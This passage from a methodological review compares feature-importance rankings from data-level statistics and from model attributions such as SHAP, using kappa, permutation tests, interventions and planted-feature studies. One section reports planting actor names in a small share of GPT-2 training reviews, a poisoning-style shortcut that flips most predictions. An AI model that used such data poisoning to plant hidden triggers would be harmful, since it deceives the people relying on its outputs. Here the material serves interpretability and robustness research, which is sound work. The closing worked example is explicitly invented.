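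Kim and colleagues compared a random forest's SHAP values with the coefficients of a linear regression on seven datasets, on subjects from air quality to house prices. They fitted the regression to the forest's output instead of the true outcome, so both lists of important features describe the model. The study still shows how much two lists can differ when the only change is from SHAP to a measure that detects linear trends.

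### The top of the lists

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, chi-square, the random forest and the logistic regression all ranked the same feature first. This feature records whether the single model had answered correctly. Two unrelated rankings of 245 features would have the same first feature only 0.4% of the time, so this agreement is strong evidence that the rankings are related. But mutual information ranked the feature third, so the kappa for lists of one feature depends entirely on the data-level statistic. Compared with either the random forest or the logistic regression, chi-square gives a kappa of 1 and mutual information gives −0.004.

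This feature was also unusually easy to find, because almost any reasonable method would rank it highly. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so if the model could answer a question alone, the group probably could too. When Zhao and colleagues added this feature and three related ones to their main classifier, its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 81.2% for groups of Llama models and from 80.7% to 91.6% for groups of Qwen models.

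The paper's figures show little agreement between methods below the first few places, although it describes the top rankings as remarkably consistent. Zhao and colleagues averaged each feature's rank in the random forest with its rank in the logistic regression. The five best averages were 1.0, 4.0, 6.5, 23.0 and 23.5. Any feature in the top 22 of both models must average 22 or better, and only three do, so the two top-22 lists share exactly three features. Similar reasoning gives the possible overlaps for shorter lists.

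| List length (k) | Features shared by the two models | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 or 2 | 0.1 | 0.18 or 0.39 |
| 10 | 2 or 3 | 0.4 | 0.17 or 0.27 |
| 22 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Two unrelated lists of 22 features would share at least three about 31% of the time. The random forest and the logistic regression agree on a few strong predictors but show no clear agreement on the rest.

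Below the leading features, each method favoured different features. The random forest favoured the length of the final answer, and the logistic regression favoured uncertainty in the answer and whether it had the right format. Chi-square favoured the quartiles of uncertainty, while mutual information favoured total uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues expected these differences because they had deliberately included closely related features, such as the mean and median of the same quantity.

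In the 3D-printing study, by contrast, mutual information and SHAP shared none of their top five features, and agreement was no better than chance at k = 5 or k = 10. These short lists may have differed because some features were redundant, since the peak, amplitude and standard deviation of a vibration signal all measure how strong the vibration is.

### Lists that cover most of the features

Kim and colleagues took the top five features by SHAP and counted how many were missing from the top five by regression coefficient. They averaged this count over 20 random splits of each table. The count was always zero for the power-plant and airfoil tables because they have only four and five usable features, so both lists had to contain every feature, although Kim and colleagues interpret the result as close agreement.

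The standard versions of three other tables have eight inputs, which is enough to calculate kappa. Two lists of five features, chosen at random from the same eight, share 62.5% of their features on average.

| Table | Inputs | SHAP features missing from the coefficient list | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | 4 | 0% | undefined |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | 0% | undefined |
| Energy efficiency | 8 | 4% | 0.89 |
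| Concrete strength | 8 | 16% | 0.57 |
| California housing | 8 | 29% | 0.23 |

The other two tables, air quality and bike sharing, had more missing features, at 30% and 34%, but not necessarily less agreement. The standard bike-sharing table has 12 numerical inputs after removing two columns that add up to the value being predicted. If the study used all 12, unrelated lists would share only 42% of their features, and kappa would be about 0.42. Bike sharing would then have the most missing features of the seven tables but a higher kappa than California housing.

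The paper's worked example on the California data also shows that a feature can matter to a model without having a linear trend. Median income ranked first by both SHAP and coefficient. Average household occupancy ranked second by SHAP, but its coefficient was only −0.03, with a confidence interval that included zero. Either a curved effect or a few extreme values that dominate the straight-line fit would produce this pattern.

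Two methods can agree on which features belong in the top five but order them differently. In the energy-efficiency example, SHAP ranked the compactness of a building fifth, while its regression coefficient was the second largest. Spearman's correlation between the two orders was 0.20 in that example and 0.40 in the California one. These values are imprecise because each covers only five features, and each regression included only the five that SHAP had selected.

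These results come closest to comparing the data with the model where the forest is most accurate. In the energy-efficiency example, the forest explained 98.7% of the variation in heating load in the data set aside for explanations. Its output is therefore almost the same as the true outcome, and a regression on either would probably have similar coefficients. In the California example, the forest explained 74.8% of the variation, so a list of important features based on the true outcome could differ more.

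The same problem affects another result of the 3D-printing study. The researchers retrained the forest on the top k features from each method. Once k reached 20, the forest performed about as well with the features chosen by mutual information as with those chosen by SHAP. The researchers suggest that performance converges because the lists become more similar. This is probably right, but even two unrelated lists of 20 features, drawn from the same 29, would share about 14 by chance.

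### Changing the measure within one level

A low kappa between data and model is hard to interpret if two measures of the same model disagree just as much. To test for this, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on five of their data tables and ranked its features with six methods based on Shapley values. The next table compares three of these methods with ordinary SHAP, again for lists of five from eight inputs. Baseline Shapley replaces missing features with fixed reference values. SAGE divides the model's accuracy, instead of its output, among the features. Conditional SHAP is the observational version of SHAP.

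| Method compared with ordinary SHAP | California housing | Concrete strength | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| SAGE | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The raw overlaps behind the bottom row are 68%, 70% and 70%, not far above the 62.5% expected by chance. Changing from ordinary to conditional SHAP altered the list more than changing from SHAP to regression coefficients did in the earlier comparison, although the earlier comparison used a random forest. Some of this disagreement may be estimation error, because conditional SHAP was approximated by treating the features as normally distributed.

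Using too few examples is a less likely explanation for most of the disagreement. In a separate test with random forests, Kim and colleagues compared SHAP rankings from 50 examples with rankings from up to 600. For the three tables with eight inputs, the top-five lists overlapped by at least 98% on average. The neural-network rankings used different algorithms and could be noisier, but the test suggests that a SHAP list can be very repeatable and still differ from one produced by another version of SHAP.

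A kappa of 0.2 between mutual information and SHAP could therefore partly reflect the version of SHAP. An analyst can check this by recalculating the model-level list with another version and comparing the two kappas. The same check is useful at the data level. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, whether the top features matched depended on the choice between chi-square and mutual information.

### Associations that depend on one dataset

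Data-level statistics usually treat the dataset as a single sample, but many large datasets combine several sources. In Fomin's collection, six sources contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. Any feature that identifies one of these sources also predicts the label. For example, one source consists of business emails, so a feature that detects email formatting would seem to indicate a benign prompt. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source from the autoencoder features 96.6% of the time.

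To find features that depended on one source, Fomin retrained the logistic regression with each source left out in turn. If w_j is the coefficient of feature j with all the sources and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient without source i, the feature's retention is

r_j = minᵢ (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 0.50, which falls to 0.40 without one source and to 0.05 without another. Its retention is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, so the model's reliance on the feature comes almost entirely from the second source. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or lower.

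The data-level measure was the firing ratio, the rate at which a feature is active on malicious prompts divided by the rate at which it is active on benign ones. The table covers the 50 features with the largest coefficients.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Stable | 13 | 23 | 36 |
| Total | 21 | 29 | 50 |

If a low firing ratio counts as a prediction that the feature is a shortcut, the two measures agree on 31 of the 50 features, or 62%. Expected chance agreement is 53.5%, so kappa is 0.18. The highest possible kappa with these totals is 0.70. Two unrelated measures with the same totals would agree at least this well 15% of the time, so the table is only weak evidence of a connection.

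Searching for shortcuts by firing ratio alone would miss 6 of the 14 and wrongly flag 13 stable features. One of the missed features had a high firing ratio, but its retention fell to 3% when Fomin left out a single source containing both malicious and benign prompts.

Part of the weak agreement may come from the firing ratio. A feature that is active on 1% of malicious prompts and 10% of benign ones has a ratio of 0.1, so it falls in the low column, although it is good evidence that a prompt is benign. Taking the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio would treat evidence of malicious and benign prompts equally. The share of shortcuts also depends on the retention cut-off, rising from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7.

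Fomin then compared the shortcuts with the stable features on four other measures, including mutual information and the difference in SHAP values between the classes. The stable features scored significantly better on all four. This suggests that the retention cut-off identifies useful features, but the SHAP result isn't independent evidence. In a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, so the average over malicious prompts minus the average over benign ones is

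w_j × (mean of x_j in malicious prompts − mean of x_j in benign prompts)

The part in brackets is a data-level statistic, so a SHAP difference between classes tends to agree with other measures of class separation, even if the model gives many features similar weights.

An analyst could also look for such shortcuts in the data by recalculating mutual information with each source left out in turn and keeping each feature's lowest score, instead of calculating it once for the pooled data. This would give a data-level counterpart to retention, and the analyst could then compare the two top-k lists with the ordinary formula for kappa. Fomin's value of 0.18 is a different kind of comparison because it covers only 50 features that the model had already selected and concerns their stability, not their importance.

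### Which features predict better

The 3D-printing study is the only one of the four that trained models on each list to test which contains the better predictors. The forest generally performed better with the top k features by SHAP than with the top k by mutual information, particularly when k was below 20. The paper argues that SHAP detects combinations of features that mutual information misses when it scores features one at a time.

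Redundancy would explain the result equally well. The top five features by mutual information might have been several statistics of the same vibration signal, which would add little to one another. The test also favours SHAP, because the researchers retrained the same kind of forest that had produced the SHAP ranking. Testing both lists with a different kind of model would be fairer.

The size of the advantage is unclear too. The researchers combined accuracy and the F1 score into a reward and report a maximum reward of 0.2 in this comparison, but the formula they give can't exceed 0.025 even for a perfect model. The held-out test set had only about 43 parts. In a related comparison, the forest trained on the best SHAP features made one error on this set, and the forest trained on all the features made three.

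A high rank also doesn't mean that a model would do badly without the feature. Zhao and colleagues removed one feature at a time from a random forest and retrained it. The biggest loss of accuracy, 1.6 percentage points, came from removing the length of the single model's answer, which had an average rank of only 23.5 in the two models. Removing the top-ranked feature reduced accuracy less, probably because another feature that measured the single model's accuracy could partly replace it. A forest with the best 25 features was slightly more accurate than one with all 245, at 86.8% compared with 85.9%.

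Fomin similarly found that removing all 14 shortcuts from the malicious-prompt classifier changed its AUROC on sources left out of training by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. A feature can thus rank highly in the data, in the model or in both without being necessary for good predictions.

### Number of features, correlation and model type

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing their results can't isolate the effect of any one factor. The table includes only the Kim and colleagues datasets with eight inputs.

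| Study | Features compared | Related features | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Data Engineering and Feature Selection* | 29 (probably) | Several statistics of each signal | Random forest | Kappa of −0.21 at k = 5 and −0.07 at k = 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 245 | Many near-duplicates | Random forest and logistic regression | Same top feature by chi-square and both models |
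| Fomin | 50 of 131,072 | Others compensate when 14 are removed | Logistic regression | Kappa of 0.18 between class separation and stability |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 | Several measures of building shape or location | Random forest | Kappa of 0.23 to 0.89 between coefficients and SHAP |

Kappa shows no clear trend with the number of features. Tables with eight inputs produced both the highest kappa and one little better than Fomin's. The number of features did predictably affect raw overlap. Overlap was high in the 3D-printing study and in several of Kim and colleagues' tables, partly because the lists covered most of the candidate features.

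The effect of correlation between features is less certain. It probably lowered agreement among the lower-ranked features in the study by Zhao and colleagues, where 43 combinations of features captured 95% of the variation in all 245. But the energy-efficiency table had the highest kappa, although four of its five leading features (height, roof area, surface area and compactness) describe the shape of the same building. Each list held five of the eight inputs, so it could include all four, and it didn't matter which one a method ranked highest. Correlation is likely to matter more when the list is short compared with the number of related features, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

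The evidence on model type is stronger. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest and a logistic regression that shared only three of their top 22 features. Thackshanaramana's experiments on 24 datasets also found that tree-based and linear models often rank features differently. However, model type can't explain all the variation in kappa, because both the lowest and the highest values in the table involved random forests.

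Two studies suggest that the choice of measure matters within a level. In one, chi-square and mutual information ranked different features first, and in the other, different versions of SHAP produced different top-five lists. There is also some evidence that different methods easily find very strong predictors. The single model's correctness and median income in California are both examples, though only the first came from a true comparison between data and model.

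Other findings rest on one case each. Only the 3D-printing study found that mutual information and SHAP shared no top features, and its lists were short enough for this to happen by chance. It is also the only study to find that features chosen by SHAP predict better than those chosen by mutual information. The finding that class separation in pooled data identifies shortcuts poorly comes from 50 features of one classifier. Fomin found that shortcuts were more common among the top features of a second language model, Gemma-3-27B (44% compared with 28%), but this doesn't show whether the firing ratio can identify them.

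## Testing which inputs the model uses

Agreement between two lists of important features doesn't show that either list is correct. Two attribution methods can share an error, for example because both compare a text with the same unsuitable baseline, and they will then agree on the wrong words. When two methods disagree, kappa doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be right about different things. Before treating a disagreement as real, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output over the same units, fill in missing features in the same way, and have small estimation errors. Even then, finding out which list describes the model better requires an experiment on the model.

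### The case against agreement as evaluation

Some researchers have judged new explanation methods by how well they agree with established ones. They judged attention weights this way, which are the numbers that set how much each token contributes to a language model's internal summary of a text. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They compared attention with five attribution methods on two models, an older recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most current language models).

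The established methods agreed on some models and not on others. On film-review sentences, two versions of SHAP had an average Kendall's tau of 0.81 for the recurrent network and 0.04 for DistilBERT. If the established methods don't agree, there is little reason to expect a new one to agree with them. Neely and colleagues add that rankings can correlate weakly even when methods highlight mostly the same words. In one sentence, nearly every method highlighted "technically", but the average correlation between their rankings was 0.01. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, since several rankings could each describe part of what a model does.

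These are good reasons not to use kappa between two attribution methods as a test of either. They apply less to a comparison between data and model. Mutual information describes the data rather than the model, so a low kappa between it and SHAP doesn't count against SHAP. It shows that the features that best predict the label differ from those the model appears to rely on, and each difference suggests a hypothesis to test. But the list of features important to the model still depends on the attribution method, so the unreliability that Neely and colleagues found remains a problem.

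They suggest having people check whether explanations match human intuition. This is a poor test of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a watermark ought to look wrong to people. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared explanations with words that people had highlighted. In three language models, how closely the two matched was almost uncorrelated (absolute correlation below 0.04) with how well the explanations did in an intervention test.

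### Reading the two-by-two table

Each cell of the table behind kappa suggests different explanations, and different tests.

| Cell | Film-review words | Possible explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists | masterpiece, boring | The model learned the association | Remove the word, then retrain with the association broken |
| Data list only | spielberg, enjoyable, failure | The word is unused, redundant or just below the cut-off | Remove the word alone, then with related words |
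| Model list only | dull, worst, moving | Interaction, suppression, attribution error, or just below the data cut-off | Edit the word in different contexts and compare with random words |
| Neither list | the other 12 | The word is irrelevant, or rare but influential | Edit the word in the reviews that contain it |

The model may not use a word even if the word is on both lists. Observational SHAP gives credit to an unused copy of a feature, so the copy could rank highly on both.

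### Removing or shuffling a feature

The simplest test is permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values. Each shuffle is random, so *xplainfi* (2026), a guide to a software package, recommends averaging the results of several shuffles.

Because ordinary shuffling can create impossible records, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, restrict the shuffle so that new values remain plausible. For numerical columns, one of their methods has four steps:

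1. Convert every column to a bell-shaped scale, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the feature from the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

Unlike ordinary shuffling, restricted shuffling measures only the information unique to the shuffled feature. Suppose a model's output, x₁ + x₂, predicts the target perfectly, and both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Ordinary shuffling of x₁ raises the mean squared error by 2. Restricted shuffling raises it by only 2 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.195, because x₂ already contains most of the information in x₁.

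Researchers interpret this gap in opposite ways. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes restricted scores as underestimates when features are highly correlated, and adds that they estimate the same quantity as dropping the feature and refitting the model. *TRIP* (2025) treats a similar gap as a sign that ordinary shuffling has inflated the scores by forcing the model to extrapolate. In the example with x₁ + x₂, the ordinary score isn't inflated, because the model does depend on x₁. Ordinary shuffling is therefore the more direct test of whether a model uses a feature, provided the model behaves sensibly on the odd inputs that shuffling creates. A high ordinary score with a low restricted one suggests that the model uses the feature but that the feature is redundant.

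### Editing one feature and keeping the rest fixed

A cleaner test is to edit a real input. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on about 25,000 film reviews. They had inserted one actor's name into a few of the positive reviews and another actor's name into a few of the negative ones. They then swapped these names into about 10,000 new reviews and left the other words unchanged.

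The planted names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Even so, the "negative" actor's name cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the "positive" actor's name cut accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

Such a shortcut could easily be absent from both top-k lists. A name that appears in 0.3% of reviews, all of them positive, has only about 0.003 bits of mutual information with the label. Its mean absolute SHAP value would also be low, because the name is missing from nearly every review. So a feature on neither list can determine the predictions for the few inputs that contain it.

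In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the whole process, from finding associations in the data to testing whether a model uses them. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed 625 patterns, each written as a line of code that could check any text for it. Ravuru and Srivastava removed faulty and duplicate patterns, kept those whose association with a label held up in a second sample, and chose the best ten.

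For each pattern, another language model rewrote sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a third model checked the meaning. In an audit, 94 of 100 rewrites kept the correct answer. A pattern counted as used if removing it significantly lowered the predicted probability of the associated label, by at least 3 percentage points.

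They tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, training each three times. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. For example, removing words shared by the two sentences lowered the probability of "follows" by up to 15 points. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, so models can differ in whether they use the same association in the data.

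The pattern with the strongest association failed the test on both models. It combined a word such as "always" in the first sentence with a word such as "never" in the second, which multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strongly associated pattern. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns they confirmed for BERT. It probably failed because only 1% of contradictions contain it, which left too few examples for a significant result.

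They also tested 13 sets of words such as "superb" and "stupid" in film reviews. Rewriting the reviews to remove these words changed BERT's predictions by less than 1 point on average, and they conclude that the model had learned to ignore them. But the rewrites had to preserve the review's sentiment, so another favourable word could replace "superb". The test shows that BERT doesn't need that exact word, but BERT may still use it when it is present.

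### Correlated groups and retraining

Testing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If a review contains both "failure" and "worst", and either is enough for a negative prediction, deleting only one doesn't change the prediction. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if a test removes such features one after another, the first one removed will wrongly appear useless. Deleting both words shows that the model relies on them, but not how much it relies on each.

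Ravuru and Srivastava ran into this problem with a toxic-comment classifier. Their rewrites removed every pattern in a comment at once, and all ten patterns passed the test. Interjections passed with a drop of 24 points in one run of BERT, but the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068) when the rewrites removed only the interjections. The other patterns may therefore have caused much of the drop.

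One can test whether the model learned to rely on a feature because of an association in the data by removing the association and retraining. For "spielberg", this could mean dropping positive reviews that mention the name until it is equally common in both classes. If the retrained model no longer responds to the name, the association probably caused the reliance.

Retraining is less useful for finding out what the original model uses. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that relies only on x₁. If a model retrained on x₂ is just as accurate, a test based on accuracy would wrongly dismiss x₁. This happens in practice, as with the malicious-prompt classifier, which lost almost no accuracy without its 14 shortcuts.

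### Unnatural inputs and random baselines

Deleting words can leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change just because the input is strange. The result also depends on which words the test deletes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two common measures. Sufficiency is how much the model's score drops when only the selected words remain, and comprehensiveness is how much it drops when those words are deleted. A good selection gives a small drop for sufficiency and a large one for comprehensiveness.

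In the review where either "failure" or "worst" is enough on its own, an explanation that selects only "worst" scores zero on both sufficiency, where zero is good, and comprehensiveness, where zero is bad. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of measure should depend on what users are meant to learn from the explanation.

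Random baselines help because deleting random words makes the text as strange as deleting chosen ones. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 72%, and with no text it is 50%. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. They beat 46 of 50 random selections of the same size, a win rate of 92%.

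Basu and Chakraborty call this strong faithfulness, but their formula gives a p-value of (4 + 1)/(50 + 1) = 0.098, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The phrase has five words and so only ten possible pairs. About a tenth of the random selections would match even the best pair, so such a test needs longer texts or results pooled over many short ones.

The win rate can also depend on how the words are removed. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with text from other reviews instead of deleting them, the win rate in this example fell from 92% to 44%. They then tested seven language models. For attention on short texts, deletion usually gave the higher win rate, but the median difference was only 1.7 points and the largest was 44. On a task with pairs of sentences, Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, while Qwen 2.5 had 77% with both. The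 result for Qwen is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the removal method.

They also report that, using deletion, explanations did worse than random words (a win rate below 50%) in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. That is fewer than the roughly half we would expect if the explanations contained no information, and only two of the 56 win rates were below 40%.

### Planted features and unknown shortcuts

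Attributions are easier to judge when researchers know what the model uses. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues planted features in the data to make this known. They took photographs of two similar bird species, replaced the labels with coin flips, and altered every photograph with a positive new label, for example by adding a watermark. The species no longer predicted the label, so an accurate model had to use the alteration. More generally, if each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger.

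Of 100 models, 70 were more than 95% accurate. SHAP did best of the five attribution methods, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution on the altered area, when the correct figure was close to 100%. The altered area covered 40% of the picture.

Attention did worse on beer reviews. Zhou and colleagues labelled the reviews at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in those labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, but these words received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. A list based on mutual information would have had "the" and "a" at the top. A low kappa between that list and one based on attention would have been entirely due to attribution error.

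A year later, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it switched more than 85% of other predictions to the class paired with that signal. The share was below 10% for the normal models they used as a comparison.

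Adebayo and colleagues compared each attribution map for X-rays of hands with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.65–0.81 for models that relied on the tag, but still 0.46–0.61 for normal models, which is a false alarm. None of the methods was reliable for the blur. Pictures without the planted signal helped little because they had no tag or pattern to highlight.

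They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Among people who hadn't been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, an attribution method. The attributions made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Even among people who had been warned, the median with SmoothGrad was 3.

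A data-level list can reveal a possible shortcut that nobody had thought of. "Spielberg" would rank highly by mutual information whether or not anyone expected a director's name to matter. But the shortcut has to be among the candidate features, and a blurred background won't be unless someone measures blur.

### SHAP on the internal features of GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions on patterns inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-2's internal activity into 32,768 features, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from those features. They ranked the features by SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. They then increased the activity of 116 features, one at a time, and measured how much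 each increase changed GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

When the probe was a small neural network, the three rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. SHAP had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and didn't predict their direction. When the probe was linear, the three methods agreed perfectly because their formulas are then identical, but their correlation with the measured effects was still only 0.26.

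Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods can't replace an intervention, and the linear probe is a good example. The low correlations are weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because SHAP was applied to the probe while the intervention tested GPT-2. The probe may have used features that indicate a sentence's sentiment but have little influence on GPT-2's next word.

In another experiment, they edited sentences so that the source of the sentiment was known. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP separated the internal features that had changed from those that hadn't with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, about chance. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that attributions often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A model-level list may therefore miss features whose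 absence affects the prediction.

### From a kappa of 0.20 to a conclusion about each word

The film-review lists share two words, which is too few to show that the lists are related, but testing the eight listed words can show which of them the classifier uses. The classifier receives only 20 ones and zeros, so an analyst can change a word's 1 to 0 without changing any other input. The analyst does this in every review that contains the word and averages the size of the change in the predicted probability. For comparison, removing a random other word from the same reviews changes the probability by 2 points. The classifier and the results below are invented.

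| Word | List | Average change (points) | Further test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | Both | 14 | Effect disappears after retraining on balanced data | Learned association |
| boring | Both | 17 | Effect disappears after retraining on balanced data | Learned association |
| spielberg | Data | 9 | Effect disappears after retraining on balanced data | Learned association, probably a shortcut |
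| enjoyable | Data | 1 | Removing related words too makes no extra difference | Not used |
| failure | Data | 2 | Large effect when removed together with "worst" | Used, but redundant |
| dull | Model | 12 | Ranks sixth at the data level | Used, just below the data cut-off |
| worst | Model | 13 | Large effect when removed together with "failure" | Used, and overlaps with "failure" |
| moving | Model | 10 | Direction depends on whether "slow" is present | Interaction |

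The classifier uses "failure", but the word would look unused if the analyst ran only the first test. Most reviews that contain "failure" also contain "worst", and either word alone is enough to keep the probability nearly unchanged. In those reviews, removing "failure" changes the probability by 1 point and removing "worst" changes it by 3, but removing both changes it by 18. "Worst" also appears in many reviews without "failure", which explains its larger average effect and its place on the model's list.

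"Moving" usually makes a positive prediction more likely, but makes it less likely when the review also contains "slow", another of the 20 words. These effects partly cancel in the data, so "moving" has little mutual information with the label, but they don't cancel in the mean absolute SHAP value. Attribution error would have been the more likely explanation if, in every context the analyst tried, removing "moving" had changed the predictions no more than removing a random word.

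The classifier uses four of the five words on the data-level list, so the low kappa doesn't mean that it ignored the associations in the data. It also uses "spielberg", even though the name isn't in the model's top five. The name ranks sixth by SHAP because few reviews contain it, but it clearly affects the predictions for those that do. The removal test can't show whether the name is a legitimate reason for a positive prediction, but Wang and Culotta's matched sentences, which have "kevin" in place of "spielberg", suggest that it isn't. The analyst should therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews that mention Spielberg, and use the model retrained on balanced data if that model is more accurate on them and no less accurate elsewhere.
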